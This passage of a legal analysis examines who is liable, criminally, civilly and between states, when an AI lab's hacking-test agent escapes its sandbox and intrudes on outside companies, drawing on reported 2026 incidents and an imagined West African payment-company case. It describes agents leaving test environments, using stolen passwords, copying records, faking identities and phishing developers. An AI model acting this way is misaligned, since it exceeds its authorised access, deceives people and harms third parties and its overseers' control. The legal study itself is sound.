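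### What carries over to a test agent

In the Lonestar and Anonymous Sudan cases, the foreign investigators had victims in their own countries. If the Californian lab's agent had harmed only the West African payment company, the FBI would have had much less reason to investigate. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern, since the fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after an attack on an American company. An African victim of the same agents could benefit from such an investigation, but only if the investigators knew about that victim. It would be worthwhile for the payment company to send them a statement of its losses, as a Lonestar executive did for Kaye's sentencing.

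In a case involving a lab's test agent, the police wouldn't have to spend time looking for the person responsible, as they did with Kaye, because the lab names itself in its first message. But there would also be no arrest to produce evidence. German police found Kaye's conversations with Marziano on his phone, and Lonestar's civil claim drew on what the criminal cases had revealed. If the police in the West African capital decide that nobody committed a crime, they would have no grounds to seek the lab's transcripts, and INTERPOL's operations would be of little help because they target criminal networks.

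It is also easier to collect money from a lab than from a hacker. Kaye and Marziano didn't turn up in court, whereas Orange Liberia was an operating business that could make an offer. Lonestar knew whom to sue, but Orange Liberia disputed both its liability and the size of the loss, and judgment took more than four years. A lab that admits the intrusion could still argue for years about the size of the loss.

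Lonestar could afford that dispute because it belonged to a large group. A small payment company couldn't, so it would have more reason to accept a reasonable early offer. To judge an offer, it would need to know what it could prove, which again depends on its logs and repair bills.

The lab's admission would settle where the intrusion came from, which is uncertain in the African Union case, but a government would still have reasons to keep quiet. If a donor country's institute had run the test, the government might well accept a private apology and some new equipment. The payment company could then get its systems repaired without its customers being told that the agent had taken their records.

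## Criminal charges and compensation claims against the lab

A payment company can ask the police to treat the intrusion as a crime, or it can sue the lab. A prosecution would probably fail in the imagined case, because laws against hacking punish people who meant to get in. A claim for compensation is more likely to succeed, but it could easily cost the company more than the intrusion did.

### Four laws against unauthorised access

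The table covers the basic offence in two countries where the lab or evaluator might be based and two where the victim might be.

| Law | Required state of mind | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Intends the unauthorised access | Covers a computer abroad if its use affects American commerce or communications |
| Britain, Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised | Enough that either the offender or the target computer was in Britain |
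| Kenya, Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018 | Intends to get access and knows that it is unauthorised | Covers acts abroad mainly if the offender is a Kenyan citizen or resident, or later comes to Kenya |
| Nigeria, Cybercrimes Act 2015 | Intends the access and has a fraudulent purpose | Enough that the victim is a citizen or resident of Nigeria |

Nigeria's law applies most widely to acts abroad, but its offence is the narrowest because the intruder must also obtain data "vital to national security", which a payment company's customer records probably aren't. Kenya's offence is broader, but its rule on acts abroad would rarely cover a Californian engineer. A court might still decide that breaking into a server in Nairobi happens in Kenya, wherever the intruder is.

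All four laws require intent, as the Budapest and UN conventions do. In the imagined case, the staff intended the agent to break into a simulated company, which they were entitled to do. A Nigerian or Kenyan prosecutor would also need a defendant in court, and the United States would be unlikely to extradite an engineer for something that isn't a crime there.

### Did anyone intend the access?

A person who orders a dog to attack somebody is responsible for the attack. The blogger seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that this rule depends on the owner having wanted the attack, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI. Lawyers have offered several replies.

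One possible basis for charging the lab is recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that one CFAA offence covers a person who accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a lab might be reckless if it switches off a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside. But in the wording they quote, the access must still be intentional, and only the damage can be reckless. The CFAA also defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. The agent in this scenario copied records without changing anything, so it may not have caused any damage under that definition.

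Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. This demanding standard is closer to what lawyers usually call knowledge.

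Prior warnings weaken a lab's defence. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies this doctrine to AI agents. Intent would be hard to prove if nobody could have anticipated what the agent did, but easier if the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent too many permissions.

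OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert in June, which looks careless, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own network and didn't show that agents would attack another company. The imagined lab had no warning before 1 April. If it ran the same exercise again in September without checking the connection, a prosecutor would have a stronger case, though failing to check is still different from deliberately staying ignorant.

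Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the CFAA, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm in 1988, and it infected about 10 per cent of the machines on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. Morris argued on appeal that he hadn't meant to do damage. The court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intend the unauthorised access, and he had written the worm to get into computers he had no right to use.

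That is the main difference from the 2026 cases. The comparison helps a prosecutor in one respect, because the court didn't require Morris to direct each intrusion himself. A lab that connected an agent to the internet and told it to break into whatever it found would be in nearly the same position as Morris, but the imagined lab did neither knowingly.

The last reply is that courts could infer intent from the agent's own behaviour. Jones Walker, an American law firm, summarises an argument by the scholars Gervais and Nay that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and attributed it to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a transcript might be good evidence of intent if it shows a model acknowledging that its target is real and carrying on. But when courts attribute intent to a company, they normally start from what some human in it knew or wanted. Matthew Tokson of the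 University of Utah told AFP that he doesn't think courts are likely to find such a state of mind in anything non-human yet.

British law leaves a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the basic British offence doesn't appear to fit the attack, and asks whether it should be a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Such an offence would fit the imagined case much better than any of the four laws, but it would need careful limits, since every hacking test carries some risk that the system will escape.

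### Investigations up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no prosecutor had publicly charged a lab with a crime over these incidents. In June, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI, but the order didn't change what counts as a crime.

American officials have mostly used consumer protection law, which doesn't require them to prove that anyone meant to hack. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on this basis, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Delaware's justice department also served a subpoena, a year after approving the company's for-profit restructuring, according to Baker's (2026) *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions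 reports of a wider investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko's (2026) *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, though no court has made such a finding.

California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents. According to Stanciuc's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, OpenAI objects that the suit singles it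 out over a problem that every major lab faces.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to make its testing safe, surrender profits, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. Fines for eighty violations would total only $200,000, but a court might instead count each user OpenAI misled as a violation. The fines wouldn't go to a foreign victim, but the case could help one by making internal records public. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

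Britain's Cabinet Office did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether anyone had contacted the police about AISI's test or whether the people affected were considering legal action, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

### Negligence in the imagined case

No court has yet ruled on what a lab owes the victim of an escaped agent. Hugging Face could have been the first victim to bring such a case, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not sue for now and asked lawmakers for clearer rules instead.

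If the payment company sued for negligence, or carelessness that causes harm, it wouldn't have to prove that anybody meant to attack it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that negligence claims may come to dominate because they are flexible and depend on the facts. In common-law countries such as Ghana and Nigeria, the company would have to prove that the lab owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused it a loss. In Togo or Côte d'Ivoire, where the law comes from the French civil code, it would have to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them.

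Duty may be the hardest of these to establish. California expects everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others, but its courts restrict claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. English law and the law of many countries that inherited it have similar restrictions. The lab would argue that its agent broke nothing. The payment company could reply that the agent had been inside its systems and that the company had to pay to make them safe again. That is a good argument for recovering the repair costs, but a weaker one for recovering income lost when nervous customers left.

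Breach is easier to show. The evaluator could have tried to reach an outside website from the sandbox before the exercise began, and either company could have checked whether the made-up name belonged to anyone. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If each had cost its victim $40,000, the expected harm would have been about 85 cents a run, and an automatic network check would probably cost less.

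The company might not need the transcripts to show carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from the event itself, without seeing the car's data. A hacking agent that appears on a stranger's server is fairly similar, and here the lab has also admitted that the connection was open by mistake.

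California has largely ruled out the defence that the agent made its own decision to attack. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that under the state's Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by blaming the technology. The lab can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury, or that others share the blame. It would certainly raise the weak password, and a court might reduce the award because of it. If somebody else found the stolen passwords in May and used them, the company seeking compensation would also have to show which losses came from the agent and not the later thief.

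To prove its loss, the company needs invoices and accounts. Repair costs are routine to prove this way, but lost business is difficult because customers leave payment companies for many reasons.

### What the earlier incidents change

A defendant is normally liable only for the kind of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. Calo expects that the first lab in court could point to the lack of precedent but later labs could not, because a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard" to anticipate "now that it's begun to happen."

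The date of the intrusion therefore matters. A lab whose agent broke into an outside company on 1 April could call the intrusion unprecedented, because nobody had publicly reported a test agent doing this. By 1 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had published accounts of similar incidents, and Anthropic's began with an internet connection left open by mistake. A judge would be unlikely to excuse a lab that hadn't checked its own internet connection by then.

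Even the April claim has some chance of success. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The lab was running the exercise because it thought the model might be good at hacking, and people often leave network connections open by mistake. The lab didn't need an earlier incident to foresee what such a model might do with an open connection.

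### Dividing the blame between lab and evaluator

Meta has already blamed its evaluator, saying that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, Independent Tribune reports. The Californian lab could likewise blame its evaluator when responding to the payment company, and the evaluator might reply that the lab had supplied a reckless model and failed to monitor the logs.

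The company doesn't have to settle that argument, because under California law a victim can generally collect its whole financial loss from any one of the responsible defendants, who can then claim a share from the others. It would make sense for the company to sue both the lab and the evaluator and collect from the lab, which is likely to have more money. A contract between the two might make the evaluator cover the lab's losses or cap what it has to pay. Such terms, which Romano Law advises businesses to review, don't limit what an outsider like the company can claim.

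The payment company's customers could sue it too, for failing to protect their records. If they do, the company should ask the lab to agree to cover those claims as well.

### Should the lab answer for its agent as an employer would?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI "would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct", even if it had hired and supervised that person carefully. He contrasts this with a break-in by the company's AI agent, where the victim has to prove that the company itself was careless, even though the victim's loss is the same and the company benefits from the work in either case.

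The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Weil, covers negligence, product liability, and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that labs pay for risks too large to insure.

LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises a technical problem with the employer comparison. An employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a tort for which the lab would be liable. LawAI proposes giving agents legal duties, which would require new law. A legislature could avoid the problem more simply by making the lab liable whenever a human who did the same thing would have been liable.

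The comparison is also limited because employers aren't liable for everything their staff do. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published his colleagues' payroll data out of spite. Employer liability fits a test agent better than it fit that employee, because the agent had been told to break into computers and picked the wrong one while trying to do so. Weil's argument is therefore persuasive for hacking tests, but it is harder to say how far it should extend to an agent that a customer has bought and instructed.

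### Where to sue

The company could sue at home, in California or possibly in London.

| | Victim's home court | California | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the lab | Probably, since the harm happened there | Yes, since the lab is based there | Only if there is a link with England, such as an English evaluator |
| Law | Usually local | California's or the victim's, depending on which state has more at stake | Usually that of the country where the harm occurred |
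| Legal costs | Lowest, but collecting the money takes a second case | High, and each side normally pays its own | High, and the loser usually pays much of the winner's |
| Transcripts | Through an American court | The lab must hand over relevant records before trial | A lab that is a defendant must disclose relevant documents |

A court in the company's own country is close to its witnesses and knows the local law. But a Californian lab with no office or bank account in that country could ignore the case and the judgment. The company would then have to ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. California enforces foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked a proper connection with the defendant. The lab would say, correctly, that it had never chosen to do anything in the country, but its agent's activity there would make that defence harder to argue.

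A victim who sues at home may still be able to get the transcripts. A US federal law, Section 1782, lets someone involved in a foreign case ask an American court for evidence from a company in its district. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, and the victim would need an American lawyer. But the request doesn't require a treaty or a criminal investigation, so Section 1782 may be the most useful law for a victim in a country outside the Budapest Convention.

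The company could also sue in California under the CFAA, which allows civil claims by anyone with at least $5,000 in losses. It would face the same problem over intent as a prosecutor, and the act rules out claims for negligently designed software. In the nearest precedent, Amazon sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that entered customers' accounts with their permission but against Amazon's wishes. Amazon won at first, but on 5 August an appeals court ruled that its CFAA claim was unlikely to succeed. Perplexity's agent was working for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a claim over a test agent could succeed.

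African claimants have repeatedly sued multinational companies in London. In *Vedanta v Lungowe*, 1,826 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a London-based mining group, and its Zambian subsidiary over pollution from a copper mine. The UK Supreme Court thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial, but in 2019 it let the case go ahead in England because the villagers couldn't have paid for such a case in Zambia or found lawyers there with enough experience to run it. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

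In *Okpabi v Shell*, tens of thousands of people from the Niger Delta sued Shell and its Nigerian subsidiary over oil spills. Two lower courts stopped the claim against the parent company because they saw too little evidence that it controlled the subsidiary. The UK Supreme Court reversed them in 2021, partly because Shell's internal documents, which the claimants hadn't yet seen, might provide that evidence. A victim whose case against an AI lab depends on transcripts they haven't yet seen could make the same argument.

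Both cases relied on a parent company in England. The payment company would first need to sue an English evaluator, or an English branch of the lab that had taken part in the test. It could then try to add the Californian lab as a second defendant. The cases were also slow. The Niger Delta claims began in 2015 and hadn't reached a full trial ten years later.

If a British government institute had run the test, London would be the obvious place to sue. People can sue the British government there much as they would a private company, whereas a West African court might have to dismiss the case because foreign states usually have immunity.

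### What the claim is worth

Hugging Face repaired its systems and also hired outside forensic specialists, as Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap*. The payment company would need to do the same on a smaller scale. The figures below are assumptions for a small company with 400 affected customers, not from a real claim.

| Loss | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic specialists | 15 days at $1,200 | $18,000 |
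| Staff time | 30 days at $150 | $4,500 |
| Rebuilt servers and new credentials | Fixed sum | $5,000 |
| Lost business | 10 per cent of a $40,000 monthly profit, for three months | $12,000 |
| Customer notices | 400 at $5 | $2,000 |
| Total | | $41,500 |

If a court took off 20 per cent for the weak password, the company would receive $33,200.

If a full trial in California cost the company $400,000, it would spend about 12 times the $33,200 it could win. Assuming a 60 per cent chance of winning and the same deduction for the password, its loss would have to be about $833,000 before the case was worth bringing. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings wouldn't take the case, since a 40 per cent share would be only $13,280.

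Suing in London would be riskier. If each side spent $400,000 and the winner recovered 65 per cent of its costs, the company would end up $106,800 worse off after winning and $660,000 worse off after losing. Even if the company sued at home, spending $15,000 on a trial and $30,000 on enforcing the judgment in California would exceed the award. California has a simpler procedure for claims of up to $35,000, which limits each side's questions and requests for documents. That might reduce the cost to roughly the value of the claim, but it would also restrict the search for transcripts.

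Each victim pays less if they sue together, as victims did in the Zambian and Nigerian cases. Thirty companies with the same loss could split the cost of a $400,000 case, paying about $13,300 each, and one set of experts could read the transcripts for all of them. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations, so a group of thirty is conceivable. But most of those organisations are unnamed, and a payment company in West Africa would have trouble finding the others unless a regulator or a court published the list.

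### Payment without a lawsuit

The simplest alternative is for the lab to pay voluntarily. The $41,500 bill is less than its lawyers would charge to contest the claim, and settling would spare it from having to hand over its transcripts in court. The payment company should be careful not to sign away all its claims in August, because it could then recover nothing if stolen passwords were used in a fraud in November. It could accept the repair costs at once and keep the right to claim for later misuse. However, voluntary payment depends on the lab's goodwill, and an obscure victim has little bargaining power.

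Insurance might cover part of the loss. If the payment company has a cyber policy, its insurer could pay for the repairs and then pursue the lab, which it can afford to do for longer than the company could. Many small companies have no such policy. Labs can insure themselves against claims, but the law firm Vorys warns of possible gaps in cyber, professional liability and directors' policies when AI is involved. A government could make liability insurance compulsory for hacking tests, as most do for cars. Insurers would then have a reason to ask labs whether they had checked the test's network connection.

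Strict liability would make the lab pay without proof of carelessness. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, called for this after the Hugging Face attack. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose it under current law if they regard AI as socially useful, so it would probably require a statute. The usual objection, that strict liability discourages valuable work, is fairly weak for escaped test agents, because the lab could avoid nearly all the cost by containing its tests and the outsider gets nothing from the experiment. Strict liability would make a Californian trial cheaper for a small claimant only by removing the argument over carelessness.

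Europe's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, won't help the payment company either. They make it easier to claim for harm from defective software, but only individuals can claim, and only for products on the market. An unreleased model in a test isn't on the market, because it hasn't been sold or supplied to anyone.

A compensation fund like the one for oil spills would deal with the cost of suing. Under international conventions, a tanker's owner is liable without proof of fault up to a limit and must carry insurance, and a fund financed by companies that receive oil pays much of what remains. Claimants send in their bills and normally don't need to go to court. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) similarly recommends looking at how several approaches to harm from AI agents might work together.

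The fund could cover small intrusions cheaply. A levy of one dollar on each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would have raised $141,006, enough to pay three claims of $41,500 and leave $16,506 for administration. An attack as large as the one on Hugging Face would empty the fund immediately, so insurance or lawsuits would still have to cover large losses.

The fund could treat the lab's notice as proof of the intrusion and check only the bills, which might allow it to pay within weeks. If the lab that sent the notice had to reimburse the fund for every payment, it would have another reason not to search its transcripts for intrusions. Financing the fund through a levy on all labs would avoid that, and the fund could charge extra to a lab whose intrusion came to light only because someone else found it.

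## What one state can claim from another

A lawsuit or a compensation fund would settle what the lab owes the payment company. The payment company's government may also have a claim, but only against another state. That claim is weak if a private lab ran the test, because a company's accident normally doesn't count as an act of its country. It is stronger if a government institute ran the test, though Britain and the African Union disagree about whether the intrusion would break any rule of international law.

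### When an act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts treat much of the articles as customary law, which binds every state, although the articles aren't a treaty. A state is responsible for an act if the act counts as its own (legal attribution) and breaches one of its international obligations.

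| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Private lab's test | Government institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any organ of the state, at any level and with any function | No | Yes |
| 5 | Other bodies, while they use public powers that the law gives them | Normally no | Only relevant if the institute is legally separate from the government |
| 7 | The same organs and bodies when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions | No | Yes for the staff, less certain for the agent |
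| 8 | People or companies acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Only if the government directed the operation | Not needed |

Article 5 applies only if a law gives the company public powers. The Commission's examples include security firms that guard prisoners and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A lab testing its own product has no such powers, though that could change if a law required safety tests and put private evaluators in charge of them.

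Government money wouldn't make the lab's test an American act either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that heavy American subsidies to the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, didn't make the contras' abuses American acts. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", but it was deciding a different legal question. The Commission adds that Article 8 doesn't cover conduct that was peripheral to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control", which describes an escaped test agent's conduct well.

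AISI is in a different position because it is part of a British government department. Article 4 covers its official work, even when the models it uses are American. Martin's *control ownership perspective* reaches the same conclusion about practical responsibility, because the operation was AISI's and not the labs'.

### Are the agent's own choices the state's conduct?

In the variant of the imagined case, the institute's staff told the agent to attack a simulated company, and it attacked a real one. Article 7 seems to cover this, since it makes a state responsible even when its officials ignore orders. In a case from the 1920s, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means their rank gave them.

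But Article 7 concerns organs, people and legal entities, and software is none of these. The Commission also says that an act of a state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". The victim state therefore has to connect the intrusion to the staff, and it could do this in two ways.

The injured state could argue that the agent was the institute's tool and that whatever it did was the institute's act, because the staff started it and gave it a network connection. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) takes this approach to military systems. If a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, Article 4 makes the state responsible, regardless of who or what carried out the action. A testing institute, unlike a military command, doesn't mean to act on anyone else's systems. That difference may not matter, because the Commission's articles don't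 require fault or intent to harm unless the particular obligation does.

The victim state could instead argue, more cautiously, that Britain's act was the staff's carelessness in leaving the connection open, since an omission can also be an act of state. But the victim state would then have to show that Britain had an obligation to be careful, and Britain denies that any such obligation binds it in cyberspace. Under the first argument, the intrusion itself may be the breach, even if nobody was careless.

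The first argument seems better. If a government drone strays over a border because of a software fault, it has still entered foreign airspace, and few lawyers would doubt that the intrusion was that state's act. Britain could reply that the agent, unlike the stray drone, chose its target. It could also cite the Commission's view that a causal link alone isn't enough for attribution. No international court has ruled on the question.

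### Did the intrusion break an international rule?

The obvious rule for the harmed state to invoke is respect for its sovereignty. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs doesn't apply, because it covers only coercive acts and the agent wasn't trying to make a government do anything.

The African Union takes the strictest view of sovereignty. Its Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted a position on 29 January 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. *Common position of the African Union (2024)* (2024), from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), reproduces most of the text. Under paragraph 16, any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. The rule "does not include a de minimis threshold of harmful effects", so the victim state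 doesn't have to show any damage. The Union argues that a threshold would favour states with the most advanced technology, which could break in without doing much damage.

Before the African Union, only France, Iran and Switzerland had taken the view that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without causing harm, according to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). The United States, Germany and New Zealand were among those that required some harm, such as physical damage or a loss of function. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law has no specific rule on sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention, and the government has kept to that view.

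If the institute's agent copied the payment company's records, the access would be unlawful under the African Union's text but probably not under the American view, and Britain doesn't recognise the rule. The African text doesn't bind Britain, but it is useful evidence of what many states think the law is, and customary law develops partly from such statements.

The location of the database weakens even the West African state's claim. The agent entered web servers in the West African capital, but it took the customer records from a machine in Europe, so the European state has the more direct complaint about the records. Under paragraph 16, an operation may also violate the sovereignty of a third state if it causes effects there, such as a loss of function. That would support the West African claim if payments there had stopped, but in the imagined case they didn't.

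Lawyers have begun to ask whether a state can violate sovereignty by accident. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI interfering with another country without its operators' knowledge, and asks whether the rule against violating sovereignty has a mental element. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI strengthens an existing trend towards judging states by effects, because the opacity of AI systems makes intentions hard or impossible to establish. This would help a victim state, which can see the effects but may not be able to prove intent.

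Law firms have discussed AISI's incident mainly as a warning to businesses. In *For the General Counsel*, Lowenstein Sandler expects disputes over how organisations establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was among the authorities told on the day the tests stopped. Neither piece discusses what Britain might owe another state.

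On the known facts, it probably owes little. AISI's agents mostly opened accounts on a public website, wrote to people and proposed code that the maintainer refused. That was deceptive, but it isn't clear that they accessed anyone's system without authorisation. The imagined institute would be in a worse position, because its agent used stolen passwords on a private company's servers.

### What reparation would mean

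Under Article 31, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury it caused, whether material or moral. That can mean restoring what the victim had before, paying money, or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology.

A breach of sovereignty that does no damage may entitle the injured state only to a declaration that the other state broke the law. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ declared that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission. The court considered that declaration sufficient.

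The West African government could reasonably ask for an apology, an assurance that the institute had fixed its controls, and reimbursement for the costs of its own CSIRT and police. The payment company's $41,500 would be harder to claim. A state that takes up a company's claim normally has to show that the company has already tried the courts of the responsible state. The company would first have to sue in London, which would cost far more than it could win.

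### Due diligence

If a private lab ran the test, the victim state's best argument is that the home state should have prevented or stopped the harm. This duty, called due diligence, also comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and hadn't warned anyone, though the court didn't find that Albania had laid them. It said every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Albania refused to pay the compensation the court awarded and settled only in the 1990s.

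In 2015 a UN group of government experts included a version of this duty in a list of norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The norms are voluntary, so states still disagree about whether a binding duty exists alongside them. The table is based on the national statements in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*.

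| View of due diligence in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
| Binding | The African Union, Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Not established as binding | Britain, Israel, New Zealand, the United States |
| Undecided | Canada |

Britain and the United States, the two home states that matter most here, do not accept the duty, even though Britain won the case that established it. Britain argues that states wouldn't have called the UN norm non-binding if they already had a legal duty.

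Under the African Union's version, a state must take the measures its capacity allows to prevent or stop a wrongful act that it knows or should know about, but it doesn't have to succeed. A state's control of its territory doesn't by itself prove that it knew about the act. The text also makes allowance for developing countries' smaller resources, which Völkerrechtsblog's *divergent digital futures* describes as an emerging "developmentalist" approach. This protects a West African state from blame when criminals misuse its networks, and by the same reasoning the United States must do much more. The position also gives technology companies a responsibility to identify and prevent harm to human rights, including privacy, but it doesn't set out how a victim could enforce this.

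Even if the duty did bind the United States, the imagined case would probably not breach it. Nobody in the American government knew about the intrusion on 1 April, and it was over long before anyone found out. Several states also limit the duty to serious consequences, which would include a week-long shutdown of a country's mobile payments but probably not the copying of several hundred records.

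The United States might learn of an intrusion through the reporting laws. If the lab reported one to California's emergency office, a victim state could argue that the United States then knew, because the Commission treats the organs of a federal state's component units as organs of the state itself. Austria says that a state which knows of harmful activity must at least inform the injured state, and Costa Rica gives the same step as an example of diligence. On this view, the United States would have to pass California's report to the West African government. The United States would disagree, and no court has tested the argument.

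Later victims have a better case that the US government knew of the risk, because by September 2026 anyone in Washington could read that test agents had escaped from several labs. Ireland says that a state aware of an identifiable risk must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm, though its example concerns people who intend a harmful operation. Norway, however, sees no general obligation to prevent cyber operations. It would be hard to call a state diligent if it knew test agents were escaping and required no containment, but a victim state would still have to show serious harm.

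### Other accidents that crossed borders

States have sometimes accepted responsibility for accidents without anyone proving that they intended harm, or even that they were careless.

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a private smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 it ordered controls on the smelter. It held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, where clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. So Canada paid for a private company's pollution, but the tribunal existed only because Canada had agreed to it, at the request of a much more powerful neighbour.

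The 1972 space liability convention is more generous to victims. The state that launches a space object is liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, even if a private company owns the object. The victim state can claim through diplomatic channels without anyone having to go to court first. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, claimed about 6 million, and accepted 3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union never admitted liability.

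The Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss put the main burden on the operator of a hazardous activity. Under the principles, states should ensure that victims get prompt compensation without having to prove fault, if necessary through insurance or an industry fund. The state where an accident happens should also notify the other states affected.

| Regime | What a similar rule would give the victim state | Why the existing one doesn't cover the agent |
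|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter | Damages from the home state and supervised controls on later tests | The tribunal dealt with serious injury by fumes, and both states had agreed to arbitrate |
| 1972 space convention | The repair bill from the home state, without proof of fault | It covers only space objects, and only injury to people and damage to property |
| 2006 principles | Prompt notice, and compensation from the lab without proof of fault | They aren't binding and apply only to harm through physical consequences |

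All three assume physical damage, which is one reason nothing similar covers software. Another is that a satellite or a smelter has a known owner, while states have spent years arguing about who was behind particular cyberattacks. A third is probably that many governments break into foreign computers on purpose and wouldn't want a treaty that made them pay for every intrusion traced to their territory.

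Israel objects in principle that due diligence suits a polluting power plant, which a state can regulate, better than cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised. That fairly describes the internet as a whole, but a lab's hacking test looks much more like the power plant, because a few identifiable companies run the most capable models, keep records, and are in places known to their governments. A treaty limited to test agents could therefore copy the space convention without making states liable for every hacker. Under such a treaty, the lab's home state would pay the victim's proven costs and recover them from the lab.

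### What a small state can do now

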